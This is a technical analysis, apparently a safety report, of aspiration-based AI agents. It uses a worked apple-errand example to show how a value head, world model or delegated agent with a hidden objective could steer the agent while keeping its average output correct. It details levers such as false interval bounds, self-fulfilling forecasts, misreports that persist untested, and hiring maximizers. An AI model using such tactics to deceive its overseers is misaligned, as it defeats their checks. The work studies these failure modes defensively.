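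This second failure resembles the case of the 12-apple crate, in which the robot maximized because the market could not supply its target number of apples. Here the market can supply them, and the agent maximizes only because its estimates are too low. For example, Dumas's Q-learning code starts every estimate in the untrained table at 0, so any positive aspiration is initially higher than all the estimates. As soon as one action has a positive estimate, the rule favours the action with the highest estimate.

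Overestimates make the agent fall short of its aspiration. If the value head doubled every figure, the robot would bring home 1.25 apples instead of 2.5. Underestimates are the greater safety concern because they push the agent towards the extreme that the aspiration was supposed to avoid.

The comparison between 100,000 and 1 million steps is good evidence for this account, but not conclusive, because longer training changes many things about a network. However, the policies behind the bounds had stopped changing, and the hard update, which depends less on exact values, did not improve with the extra steps. The size of the estimates is therefore the most likely cause. A cleaner experiment, which Dumas doesn't report, would halve the outputs of a well-trained value head and check whether the returns double.

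The overshoot in these experiments arose because each network was still learning to predict returns, and no component needed a goal of its own to produce it. So when an aspiration agent collects too much, that isn't by itself a sign of a hidden maximizer, although a value head that deliberately gave low estimates would have the same effect on the rule.

### After 2023

Dumas judged that the method was not yet stable enough to replace its maximizing counterpart. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* attributes the difficulties more to the learning algorithms than to the aspiration-based policies the team wanted to study. Heitzig then switched to planning with a known world model, which "worked much better".

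Dima and colleagues say in a footnote that their planning algorithm can be "straightforwardly adapted to learning". Keeping the guarantee would be harder, because the method would need an accurate estimate of every metric for each reference policy. SatisfIA still lists reinforcement learning among its methods, but the project does not seem to have published a larger version of Dumas's experiments.

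There has been more work on a related design, the Decision Transformer, which Heitzig's team considers the closest existing relative of its own agents. It is a transformer network, the type used in language models, that learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action from past states, past actions and the return still to come. At run time, the user enters a desired return. Like an aspiration rule with a value head beneath it, the Decision Transformer has to turn a requested return into behaviour, but one network chooses the action directly and no hand-written rule mixes the options.

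The Decision Transformer also uses a hard update. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* that it subtracts the rewards received so far from the requested return and feeds the remainder back into the network. They tested it on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with 100 episodes for each requested return. A final remainder of zero would mean a perfect match, but the remainder fell far below zero for every requested return, meaning the agent earned more reward than requested.

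The subtraction was correct, but it hardly influenced the actions. Tanaka and colleagues found that the network gave most of its attention (the weights that determine how much each input contributes) to the states and very little to the remaining return. When they changed the architecture so that the network had to use the return, the average gap between requested and actual return fell by 54.9 per cent in MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot tasks, and by 34.4 per cent in Atari games. A hard update can correct for false estimates only if the part that chooses the action responds to it. Dumas's explicit rule guarantees that response, but a single trained network does not.

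In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) compared several descendants of the Decision Transformer, running 30 episodes for each requested return, and still found large mismatches between requested and achieved returns. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing the request made almost no difference. They also observe that some methods improve performance with a learned value function, which often pushes the agent towards the highest-valued actions whatever return the user requested.

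Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-Align DT, uses a learned value function more cautiously. During training, it raises or lowers the requested return and applies a penalty only if the estimated value of the chosen action moves in the opposite direction. They chose this check because value functions trained on fixed data are prone to errors of scale, so the order of two estimates is safer to use than their size. Dumas drew the same distinction between order and size, but here it shapes the training method.

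Checking order alone doesn't determine how much an agent should collect, since an agent that always delivered twice the request would pass. Q-Align DT learns the scale by imitating recorded episodes whose returns are known. In Yang and Zhang's experiments, combining the check with imitation follows requests much more closely than earlier methods do. In their theory, if the data cover all possible actions, the agent's choice approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the request grows without limit. Yang and Zhang count this as an advantage, because researchers usually evaluate such models by requesting a very high return.

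## Can a value head with its own objective steer the rule?

A value head that outputs false values can steer the rule completely if nothing checks those values against the world, because the rule has no other source of information. A subtler head could redirect the robot while still giving the household exactly the average number of apples it asked for. Training may never produce such a head, though, because the head would have to meet four demanding conditions.

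This report's own calculations apply Algorithm 1 to SatisfIA's published errand, changing only the head's outputs and keeping the aspiration at 2.5 apples. With correct values, staying at home is worth 0, taking the bus 2 to 4 and walking 3 to 6. A robot that randomizes between staying and walking goes to the market on 5/6 of its errands and buys one pack on each trip.

### Six apples, recorded as 2.5

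Suppose the head multiplies every value by 5/12. Walking now appears to be worth 1.25 to 2.5 apples, and the bus about 0.8 to 1.7. Only walking reaches the aspiration, so the robot has to use it as the over-achieving action. Walking's action-aspiration is exactly 2.5, so the robot walks every time, whichever action it picked as the alternative.

The aspiration is at the top of walking's range, so λ is 1 and the robot reaches the market aiming for the top of the range there. The head values one pack at 1.25 apples and two packs at 2.5, so the robot buys two. It brings home six apples on every errand. This is the maximizing policy, but the rule calculates an expected Total of 2.5.

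Multiplying every value by *k* has the same effect as dividing the aspiration by *k*. A factor of 5/6 turns a request for 2.5 apples into a request for 3, and a factor of 5/12 turns it into a request for 6. With any smaller factor, the request would look infeasible, and a program that checks feasibility would refuse it. A maximizer's choice would not change, because it depends only on how the values are ranked.

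A single false value can also be enough to steer the rule. Suppose the robot's candidates are staying at home and walking, and every value is correct except walking's lower bound, which the head gives as 2.5 instead of 3. The aspiration now falls inside walking's range, so the robot always walks. Because λ is 0, at the market it aims for the bottom of the range, which the head correctly gives as 3, and buys one pack. Its average rises from 2.5 apples to 3. Walking always leads to the market, so it can't be worth less than being there. The head's values therefore contradict each other, but the rule never compares them.

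### Four levers

False values affect the robot's behaviour in four ways. The interval bounds determine where the rule clips the aspiration. The clipped values set the mixing probability. The position of an action-aspiration within its range sets λ, which in turn sets the target the robot carries into the next state. Finally, if the rule compares values when it picks its two candidates, the head influences which actions the robot considers.

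| Lever | False output | Effect on the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Walking's lower bound is 2.5, not 3 | The robot always walks and averages 3 apples |
| Mixing probability | Walking's lower bound is 5, not 3 | The robot walks on half its errands and averages 1.5 apples |
| Rescaling | Walking is worth 1 to 2.5, not 3 to 6 | The robot always walks, aims for 6 at the market and gets 6 |
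| Choice of candidates | The bus's lower bound is 3.5, not 2 | The robot stops taking the bus and still averages 2.5 apples |

The first three rows assume two candidate actions, staying at home and walking. In the second row, a *higher* value for walking makes the robot walk less, because it must stay at home more often to balance an action that seems to deliver more than the household wants. If the head gives walking's lower bound as *x*, where *x* is between 2.5 and 6, the robot walks with probability 2.5/*x*.

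A head that ignored accuracy could determine every action. It would assign its preferred action a range of 0 to 1,000 apples and every other action exactly 1,000. The preferred action's range then contains any ordinary aspiration, while the other actions' values exceed it. Whatever pair the rule picks, the preferred action has to be the under-achieving one, and since it matches the aspiration exactly, the robot takes it with certainty. The head can repeat this in the next state without any information about the aspiration.

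A dishonest head could control a maximizer just as easily, by giving its preferred action the highest value. So the aspiration rule is no worse than a maximizer against a head that will output anything, but it is more exposed to modest errors of scale. Anyone who counted the apples the robot brought home would notice that values of 1,000 apples were wrong, so a head that had to avoid detection would need to keep the average right.

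### The same average, more trips to the market

Suppose the component objective is market visits and the true average must stay at 2.5 apples per errand. A visit yields 3 to 6 apples, so the robot has to reach the market on between 5/12 (2.5/6) and 5/6 (2.5/3) of its errands. It buys two packs per visit at the lower end and one at the upper end. A head that favours visits can therefore double them from the minimum without changing the average.

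The last row of the table shows how one false value could do this. Suppose the robot picks its candidates by their closeness to the current aspiration, the simple criterion Dima and colleagues suggest. With correct values, it always takes the bus and reaches the market on 2/3 of its errands. If the head raises the bus's lower bound from 2 to 3.5, walking, at 3, becomes the nearest over-achieving action, and staying at home is the only under-achieving action left. The robot then walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack.

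Visits have risen from 2/3 to 5/6, the highest level the aspiration allows, and the average is still exactly 2.5 apples. A household that kept records would notice only an improvement, because the standard deviation falls from about 2.1 to 1.1. The robot never takes the bus again, so nothing in its later errands contradicts the false value.

A head with the opposite objective could cut visits to 5/12 by valuing the market as if the robot always bought two packs there and adjusting the values of walking and the bus to match. The guarantee would still hold, since the proof works for the values of any two fixed policies. Each number would be the true value of some policy, but not of the minimizing policy the rule specifies.

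### How much can a component gain at a fixed average?

The same reasoning applies to any component objective. Let *u* be a number that depends on how an errand goes, such as visits to the market or money spent. An aspiration fixes the expected Total at *e* and says nothing else about the policy. The most that a component could obtain is

*G*(*e*) = the largest expected *u* over all policies whose expected Total is *e*.

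This is an ordinary maximization under a constraint, and *G* has a useful shape. Take two aspirations, *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the best policy for each. Before setting out, the robot could toss a weighted coin and follow the first policy with probability μ and the second otherwise. Its expected Total would be μ*e*₁ + (1 − μ)*e*₂, and its expected *u* would be μ*G*(*e*₁) + (1 − μ)*G*(*e*₂). The best policy for the intermediate aspiration must do at least as well as this coin toss, so

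*G*(μ*e*₁ + (1 − μ)*e*₂) ≥ μ*G*(*e*₁) + (1 − μ)*G*(*e*₂).

That makes *G* concave, meaning its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove the corresponding result for agents that maximize one discounted reward while keeping others above set minimums. Instead of using the coin, they average how often each of the two policies takes each action in each state, and use the fact that some single policy produces those averages.

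For the apple errand, one can work out *G* from the plans that don't randomize. Dima and colleagues prove that mixtures of such plans cover every combination of expected Totals that a policy can reach. Market visits can serve as a second metric.

| Plan | Average apples | Market visits per errand |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Take the bus, buy one pack | 2 | 2/3 |
| Walk, buy one pack | 3 | 1 |
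| Take the bus, buy two packs | 4 | 2/3 |
| Walk, buy two packs | 6 | 1 |

The highest attainable number of visits is *e*/3 for aspirations up to 3 apples and 1 for aspirations from 3 to 6. The lowest is *e*/6 throughout. At 2.5 apples these formulas give 5/6 and 5/12, as before.

Concavity limits how much a moderate aspiration can reduce a component's gain. Suppose a component would do best at some Total *e*\*, and the household picks an aspiration halfway between the lowest feasible Total and *e*\*. The component can still obtain at least half of the gain it would have made at *e*\*. On the apple errand, the range of possible market visits is widest at 3 apples, where the robot can go on anywhere from half of all errands to every errand. There is no such range at 0 apples, where the robot must avoid the market, or at 6, where it must go every time. SatisfIA prefers targets well inside the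 feasible range because they keep the agent away from extreme actions, but these targets also leave the most freedom to an objective the household isn't tracking.

If pursuing *u* doesn't reduce the number of apples, *G* is flat and the aspiration doesn't limit how much *u* the component can get. A component whose objective was to send as many messages as possible could have the robot send them from the kitchen, the bus or the market, so it could reach its maximum with any number of apples. An aspiration interval is looser still. If the household accepts an average from 2 to 3 apples, the robot can go to the market on every errand by always walking and buying one pack.

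Paternain and colleagues also show that their constrained problem has the same best value as an unconstrained one that adds a suitably weighted reward for each constraint. Their proof assumes that some policy meets all the constraints with room to spare. On the finite apple errand, linear programming gives the same result for an exact target, and the weight can be negative. At 2.5 apples, the equivalent score is market visits minus a third of the apples. Staying at home and both plans that buy one pack score 0, while the plans that buy two packs score less. A robot that walks on 5/6 of its errands and buys one pack therefore gets the highest possible score. It satisfies the aspiration exactly, and a maximizer of this weighted sum could behave the same way.

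### What further metrics remove

The household can constrain more than the average number of apples. On the errand, the robot has to choose in two states, with three options at home and two at the market. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so a policy has three independent quantities to set. Fixing the average leaves two of them free.

With an average of 2.5 apples, the variance and the number of visits both depend only on how often the robot buys two packs, so fixing the variance as well would settle the number of visits. But the household wants small swings, and the lowest possible variance, 1.25, comes from buying one pack on 5/6 of errands, which is also the policy with the most visits. A requirement that the household adds for its own reasons can therefore also serve a component's objective.

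Even then, a component whose objective depended on bus rides could affect how often the robot takes the bus. The robot can reach the market on 5/6 of its errands without taking the bus, or by taking it half the time and walking the other half, since 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 is also 5/6. Only a third constraint, on bus rides, would leave a single policy.

Three constraints are manageable, but a world with 1,000 decision states and ten actions in each has 9,000 independent quantities, and each exact constraint removes at most one. Relying on the number of constraints is therefore not a promising defence. Protection depends on whether the constrained metrics capture the component's objective. If *u* is a weighted sum of quantities that the household has already fixed, its expected value can't change, but if *u* is unrelated to them, even a hundred constraints may leave its maximum unchanged. To choose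 the right metric, the household would have to guess what a hidden objective might be about.

Dima and colleagues present the leftover "degrees of freedom" as an advantage of their design because the agent can use them to favour safer actions. This does favour the method, provided that trustworthy criteria settle the remaining choices before a component does. But the safety criteria also depend on predictions, so a false prediction could distort their results in the same way.

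### Four conditions

Four things must be true for a value head to actually use its levers to pursue an objective.

1. The head searches. It has to compare possible outputs, or the errands they would lead to, and settle on the output that scores best. A fixed habit of halving every value also makes the robot overshoot, as Dumas's undertrained networks did, but a habit doesn't adjust when the household changes its request.

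2. Its objective concerns the world. A search that only serves an accurate estimate is harmless. The threat requires a head that selects its output for the market visits or apples that will follow from it.

3. It represents how its reports change actions. A head that used the tactic suited to a maximizer, which is to overstate whatever it favours, would often get the opposite of what its objective required. If walking already exceeds the aspiration, overstating it makes the robot walk less. If even the best result from walking falls short of the aspiration, overstating it makes the robot walk more. To choose the right direction, the head has to know roughly where the aspiration lies. Algorithm 1 calculates its intervals without using the aspiration, so the head would have to infer it from something else, perhaps from the number of apples left in the kitchen.

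4. Its misreports survive training. The head has to keep producing false values, or keep the disposition to produce them later, through a process that penalizes errors.

The third condition makes the threat less likely than it would be beneath a maximizer. The blunt method with values of 1,000 works for any ordinary aspiration, but it still requires knowing how the rule clips. The fourth condition applies only to components that the engineers train to give accurate values. Even if every value were correct, a component that proposed the candidate actions could raise visits from 2/3 to 5/6 by offering walking and staying at home instead of the bus.

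### Would training remove the misreports?

A natural objection is that a head trained only for accuracy would not learn to give false values. Every false value increases its prediction error, and training changes the network to reduce that error. If the robot tries an action on only one errand in a hundred, training corrects that action's value slowly, but no part of the training rewards keeping it false.

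This is convincing wherever the robot's experience tests the values. The head that scales everything by 5/12 predicts 2.5 apples, but the robot returns from its first errand with 6. The head that understates walking's lower bound predicts that a robot that walks and buys as little as possible will get 2.5 apples, but the robot does exactly that and gets 3. In both cases the steering leads to a result that contradicts the head's prediction, so the false values would not last long if training continued.

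But the bounds describe extreme policies, which the deployed agent seldom follows. The upper bound at home is the value of always walking and always buying two packs, while a robot that aims for 2.5 apples by sometimes staying and sometimes walking never buys two packs. Q-learning also computes each value partly from the head's own value for the next state, so a false value at the end of a plan can make the earlier values false too. These values will all be consistent with one another until the robot tries the last step.

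The false value for the bus is the hardest to correct because the robot has to take the bus to discover that the lower bound is 2, and the reported value of 3.5 keeps it from doing so. Random exploration during training would lead it to take the bus sometimes. A head whose weights are fixed after deployment would not learn from further rides, so the concern then is whether it gave correct values in training but would give false ones in situations that training left out.

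The reply shows that false values can persist where data are scarce, but scarce data don't tend to produce errors that serve a goal. Some values will be too high and others too low. Without the first three conditions, the result is the kind of miscalibration Dumas found, which can be dangerous but isn't steering. The objection explains why training wouldn't reward misreporting, but not why training would favor an honest head over one that gives the same answers on all the training data and different answers elsewhere.

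Two design choices affect this balance. The moderate reference policies described earlier narrow the gap, because a robot aiming for 2.5 apples will often do what they do and so test their values. Training the head on how close the agent comes to its target would widen the gap, because the head would be rewarded for any numbers that brought the average to 2.5, even if they contained errors that cancelled out.

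### What learned critics show

The closest evidence about misaligned value estimates comes from actor-critic agents, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. Those estimates are used during training to measure whether the actor did better or worse than expected.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained such an agent on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A critic can therefore predict reward well in training and still track the wrong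 thing. But this critic gave no sign of having a purpose, and the researchers say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

The actor didn't follow the critic either. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's values were highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got that far. Actor-critic systems can work despite such disagreement because the actor doesn't need the critic after training. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), for example, the deployed agent has no critic. An aspiration rule uses its value head at every step, so the same mistake about the wall would directly affect its choice of action.

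During training, a critic can also affect the data later used to correct it. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined agents whose actor and critic were separate networks, linked only by the critic's value estimates. The actor's internal representation still carried 37 per cent more information about value than when the two shared a network. The study's explanation is that the critic influences which experiences the actor collects. This is an inference from the measurements and doesn't imply that the critic intends this effect, but the false value for the bus would rely on the same influence.

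Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more general case in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). He imagines an agent with a learned world model, a learned value function and a planner that consults both, all of which keep learning after deployment. This agent is closer to an aspiration agent than the CoinRun agent is, because its value function takes part in every decision. Byrnes expects the value function to diverge from the sum of the rewards it is supposed to predict, partly because many value functions fit the same history. For example, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying have the same effect until the agent lies undetected. The learning algorithm may also credit the wrong cause, as a person might mistake the first symptoms of flu for love.

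Byrnes also argues that an agent with goals in the world and an understanding of its own motivation would try to control what it learns. People already do this when they leave their phones across the room to reduce the temptation to check them. *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* gives the example of someone who refuses a drug for fear of becoming addicted, which would change their goals. A robot that never takes the bus misses the experience that would correct its value head, and a head that met all four conditions could cause this deliberately. In Byrnes's examples, however, the whole agent manages its own learning, while a value head alone would have to do so through the numbers it gives to the rule.

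The aspiration rule offers some protection against a danger in Byrnes's kind of design. A planner that looks for the highest value tends to find situations that the critic overrates. *h jepa might be technically alignable in a modified form* describes an AI's brainstorming as "actively seeking out such anomalies". Suppose the value head mistakenly assigns 1,000 apples to some strange action. A maximizer takes that action every time, but a robot that aims for 2.5 apples and pairs the action with staying at home takes it with probability 2.5/1,000, or once in 400 errands. If the robot's criterion favours nearby aspirations, it won't consider the action at all while walking is available.

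Byrnes considers a full planner hidden inside another component an exotic failure, unlikely in agents of this type and largely preventable. His main worry is that the planner that does the searching in his design could exploit errors in the value function, which can happen without a hidden planner. An aspiration rule normally doesn't search for the highest value, so no optimizer exploits the errors of a value function beneath it unless the value head does the searching itself.

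## Can a world model or a delegated subtask carry optimization past the rule?

A world model and a delegated subtask can both carry optimization past the rule, even if every number that reaches the rule is correct. A world model can steer the robot when its forecasts influence the events they describe. The robot's action can also be to delegate a job to another agent, and the rule doesn't account for how that agent works.

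Much of the searching inside a world model is harmless. Suppose the robot needs to know what apples will cost on Saturday. The stallholder charges whatever earns the most, so a good model may have to try every price from 10 cents to a euro, estimate the stall's profit at each, and forecast the most profitable one. This is inner optimization with profit as its criterion, but it produces only a forecast, and the stallholder would have charged that price anyway. Searching harder makes the forecast more accurate, and the proof of Algorithm 1 requires accurate forecasts.

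### Two forecasts that both come true

A forecast steers the outcome when it changes the robot's action and that action changes whether the forecast comes true. Suppose the bus driver looks out for regular passengers, so the bus reaches the market in time on 90 per cent of trips if the robot rides on more than half of its errands, but only 30 per cent if it rides less often. The aspiration is 2.5 apples, walking is still worth 3 to 6, and the robot picks the candidates whose action-aspirations lie nearest to 2.5 on either side.

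If the world model forecasts 90 per cent, the bus is worth 2.7 to 5.4 apples. It is the nearest over-achieving action, and staying at home is the only under-achieving one. The robot therefore rides with probability 2.5/2.7, or on 93 per cent of errands, and the driver gets to know the robot, so the forecast is right.

If the model forecasts 30 per cent, the bus is worth only 0.9 to 1.8 apples and becomes the nearest under-achieving action. The robot walks with probability (2.5 − 1.8)/(3 − 1.8), or 7/12, and takes the bus on the other 5/12 of errands. That is less than half, so the driver doesn't look out for the robot, and this forecast is right too.

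| | Forecast of 90 per cent | Forecast of 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Errands by bus | 93 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Errands on foot | None | 58 per cent |
| Errands that reach the market | 83 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Purchase at the market | One pack | One pack after walking, two after the bus |
| Average number of apples | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The guarantee holds in both columns, so the aspiration doesn't favour either forecast. Whatever selects the forecast also determines how often the robot takes the bus and visits the market. A household that compared forecasts with results would find nothing wrong, whereas the false values discussed earlier could contradict the robot's experience.

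Selection can happen without any search. If engineers keep retraining the model on recent trips, the first forecast determines where later ones settle. If it is above one-third, the robot rides on more than half of its errands and the forecast settles at 90 per cent, whereas a first forecast below one-third leads to 30 per cent.

A model that anticipated the driver's reaction could deliberately choose which forecast to make. One common measure of error counts the outcome as 1 or 0, subtracts the forecast and squares the difference. For a correct forecast *f*, the average error is *f*(1 − *f*), which is 0.09 at 90 per cent and 0.21 at 30 per cent. A model that searched for the lowest error per trip would choose 90 per cent, because a punctual bus is easier to predict. This search would steer the robot even though its only objective is accuracy. A model with a component objective, such as long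 walks, could choose 30 per cent without making a false forecast.

### Does training reward such a choice?

Ordinary training on past trips takes the data as fixed, so it gives a model no direct reward for influencing later trips, but a second layer of selection can add one. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners exploit their influence on their own future data. Their basic test resembles a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its later self. One action lowers immediate reward but improves the learner's later situation, so a learner that optimizes only immediate reward should not take it. When the researchers added an outer training loop that copied the more successful learners in a population, some learners took that action. Moving learners between environments, so that none inherited the situation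 it had created, removed the effect in these tests.

The corresponding mistake with the apple robot would be to train several world models on single trips and then keep the one with the lowest error over a year. The engineers would unintentionally be favouring models that make the bus predictable.

Scoring for accuracy may also fail to produce an accurate forecast. A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for giving honest probabilities, but only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* that when the forecast does affect the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen after making it.

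To see why, suppose the driver in the bus example sees the forecast, and the chance of arriving in time is 30 per cent plus half of the forecast. The only accurate forecast is 60 per cent, which has an average squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 100 per cent raises the true chance to 80 per cent and has an average squared error of only 0.20. This inaccurate forecast scores better because it makes the bus more reliable. If the robot relies on it and pairs the bus with staying at home, it takes the bus on 5/6 of its errands, buys one pack when it arrives in time, and averages 2 apples instead of 2.5.

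Oesterheld and colleagues repair this for forecasts with two possible outcomes, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They construct scoring rules whose best reports are arbitrarily close to a forecast that comes true. They also prove that no such repair exists for more than two outcomes, and most world models have to predict far more than two. Where the repair does work, it doesn't determine which forecast to give when two of them would come true.

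Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem for language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They would prefer a predictor that doesn't choose its outputs for their consequences. An aspiration rule makes that harder to arrange, because the rule's guarantee requires forecasts that are right about the world in which the robot acts on them. A forecast could be accurate for a world in which nobody uses it and still give the wrong number of apples once the robot acts on it.

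An aspiration agent's world model supplies a forecast for every action, but the agent can test only the forecast for the action it takes. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson (2025) shows that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy under these conditions has an incentive to push the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Making several forecasters compete for a fixed total score removes this incentive. Hudson's proof assumes the decision-maker picks its favourite action, so it doesn't transfer directly to a rule that mixes two candidates. But the incentive doesn't depend on the decision-maker being a maximizer.

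### Actions with an agent inside

In SatisfIA's framework, an action can consist of specifying a subtask for another agent, according to a footnote to *Aspiration-based designs 2*. In the model, that agent is then part of the environment, and the robot's observation may be whatever the agent reports when it finishes.

The proof of Algorithm 1 uses only the probability of each state that may follow an action and the Delta that comes with it. Suppose two delivery services would each bring exactly three apples. One sends a courier to buy a pack. The other buys every apple in town, delivers three, and resells the rest at double the price. Both have a feasibility interval of 3 to 3, so when the alternative is staying at home, the rule would hire either one with probability 5/6. The household gets its average of 2.5 apples with either service. The rule constrains the subtask's expected result,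 but the delegate can still maximize to achieve it.

The robot relies on the delegate's report, so even its knowledge of the result may depend on the delegate's honesty. The robot could solve that problem by counting the apples at the door, but it still wouldn't know how the delegate got them.

The Total also omits anything a delegated service does after the episode ends, when the robot becomes inactive until its next task. If the service delivers three apples on Saturday and spends Sunday buying orchards, it still adds three apples to Saturday's Total. To catch this, the household would have to extend the episode or add a metric for what the delegate leaves behind.

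The SatisfIA team sketches a way to apply the rule to subtasks. In a hierarchical version, "buy 6 apples from this merchant" becomes a small decision problem with its own aspirations, perhaps including a limit of five minutes' waiting. The part of the system that handles the subtask also aims for set values. This is reasonable for subsystems that engineers write, but it doesn't cover a delegate that the robot hires or one that arises from training. The added aspirations also constrain only the quantities they are set for, so a five-minute limit would do nothing about the orchards.

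### The policy that comes closest

Heitzig's team agreed with the commenter on *Aspiration-based designs 2* that an agent should draw its policies from a mostly safe distribution instead of picking the ones closest to its target.

Closeness to a target is a risky criterion because a policy that corrects its own errors will hit the target more precisely than one that doesn't. An ordinary shopping plan might average 2.3 apples because the bus is unreliable. A plan that monitors the bus, bribes the driver and keeps a second robot in reserve could average exactly 2.5. An agent that searches a large set of plans for the smallest gap between the expected Total and 2.5 will therefore tend to select plans with powerful error correction. Although its target is moderate, the agent is also maximizing something about the world, which is closeness to 2.5.

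Mixing plans makes this precision unnecessary, since a mix of two ordinary plans that average 1.8 and 4.2 apples can average 2.5, even if neither plan is designed to produce that average.

Suppose one plan in a million contains a dangerous optimizer, and such plans always come closer to the target than the others. An agent that takes the closest of a million randomly drawn plans will get a dangerous one about 63 per cent of the time. If half of all plans lie above the target and half below, an agent that draws one from each side will get a dangerous plan about twice in a million attempts.

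That protection weakens as the target becomes more demanding. If only one plan in a thousand exceeds the target, dangerous plans could make up as much as one in a thousand of the plans that do. For buying apples, records of how people shop might supply the mostly safe distribution. But people also delegate, so a plan copied from them may include hiring someone else.

### Would the agent rather be a maximizer?

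An agent that can rewrite itself doesn't need an outside delegate. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that turning itself into a maximizer is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its goal. If the satisficer cares about a quantity *U*, expected *U* is at least as high with an agent that maximizes *U* as with an otherwise equivalent agent that satisfices it. If working out a good plan is hard and self-modification is easy, it is simpler to become a maximizer and let the maximizer do the planning. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents penalize maximizers.

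The inequality shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, not that it must. Several commenters objected that a satisficer already above its floor has no reason to change. Armstrong's post cites a counterexample by a commenter called BruceyB, in which the change is necessary. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. She would take the 9 because that meets her floor, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, which raises the expected total to 9, so Sally can reach her floor only by rewriting herself before the toss.

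Under Algorithm 1, she would not need to. Her feasible range before the toss runs from 8.5 to 9, so an aspiration of 9 is at the top. If she wins, rescaling raises her aspiration to 10, and she refuses the 9. She acts as a maximizer would, because 9 is the highest average the game allows, but the rule already produces that behaviour. If her aspiration were 8.75, she would toss another coin to choose between the two prizes. Her problem in BruceyB's version comes from a floor that stays at 9 after the result of the first toss has changed what she needs.

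The inequality at the centre of Armstrong's argument also doesn't work for an exact target, because a maximizer's 6 apples are too many for a robot whose target is 2.5. Armstrong makes the same point in *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017) about agents that must keep expected *U* within a range, since they can fail by getting a higher value.

Armstrong's range agents are not stable either. In one example, an agent has three actions worth 0, 4 and 11, loses one at random, and must keep its expected result between 4 and 6. Before the draw, it can plan to choose 0 over 4, 4 over 11, and 11 over 0, for an average of 5. These preferences are circular, so no maximizer could have them. But if the draw leaves 0 and 4, the agent can no longer get more than 4, so it has reason to rewrite itself before the draw.

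Algorithm 1 handles this case too. An aspiration of 5 is halfway between the lowest and highest averages feasible before the draw, 4/3 and 26/3. After the draw, the algorithm sets its target halfway between the two remaining values, at 2, 7.5 or 5.5 depending on the draw. These targets average 5, and the agent can reach each of them.

So an exact target whose value the agent rescales answers Armstrong's argument that an agent will become a maximizer of the same quantity. It doesn't exclude maximizers altogether. If hiring or building another agent is an available action, the rule assigns it a feasibility interval like any other. With an aspiration of 2.5 apples and staying at home as the other candidate, the results are:

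| Action | Feasibility interval | How often the robot takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the market | 3 to 6 | 5/6 of errands |
| Hand the errand to an apple maximizer | 6 to 6 | 5/12 of errands |
| Hand the errand to an agent that searches for the policy averaging closest to 2.5 | 2.5 to 2.5 | Every errand |

Armstrong acknowledges the kind of failure in the second row. His design doesn't exclude a random mixture of an extreme, highly optimized policy and an inefficient one. On the apple errand, such a mixture amounts to the crude rule of maximizing with probability 5/12 and otherwise doing nothing, except that another agent does the maximizing. Preferring candidates close to the aspiration would steer the robot away from the apple maximizer, since 6 is far from 2.5. But it would also steer the robot toward the third row, which contains the kind of optimizer the commenter on *Aspiration-based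 designs 2* warned about.

The third agent might also put great effort into making its average precise. A commenter on *Agents that don't become maximisers* similarly worried that an agent could gather resources without limit to raise its chance of staying in range from 99.9 per cent to 99.999. The reply was that nothing prevents or requires this, since a plan with a 90 per cent chance of success already meets a range of 0.8 to 1. A range that ended at 0.95 would rule out the extra effort, at least if the agent estimated its chance of success correctly.

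### A rule against causing maximization

*Not all non maximisers become maximisers* distinguishes an agent that would prefer to change itself from one that merely might build a different kind of successor. Armstrong counts the second as a failure of reflective stability. SatisfIA's footnote on outsourcing refers to the same idea and suggests that "do not maximize" may need a companion rule, "do not cause maximization by other agents".

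The companion rule would be difficult to write. Taken literally, it would forbid the robot to buy apples, because the purchase rewards a stallholder who maximizes profit. A narrower version could forbid the robot to build a maximizer or give one new resources, but someone would have to set a threshold for how much a purchase may add to the stallholder's resources. The robot would also need to recognize a maximizer. SatisfIA defines a maximizer by its internal procedure, while the world model describes other agents only through the states that follow from the robot's actions. Two delivery services that bring the same three apples would look identical in that model unless it also included information about how each one decides.

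## Does an aspiration bind the chain of thought of a language-model agent?

An aspiration can limit which plan a language-model agent carries out, but it doesn't constrain the reasoning that produced the plan. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and acts on the replies. Before each reply, the model may write a chain of thought in which it compares options and chooses one. Designers can attach an aspiration to the agent in three places.

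| Where the aspiration sits | What it constrains | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Nothing directly, since it is only text that influences the replies | The plan, the reasoning, and how long the agent keeps to the number |
| In a program that picks among sampled plans | The estimated Total of the chosen plan or mixture | How the model found each plan, and everything the estimate leaves out |
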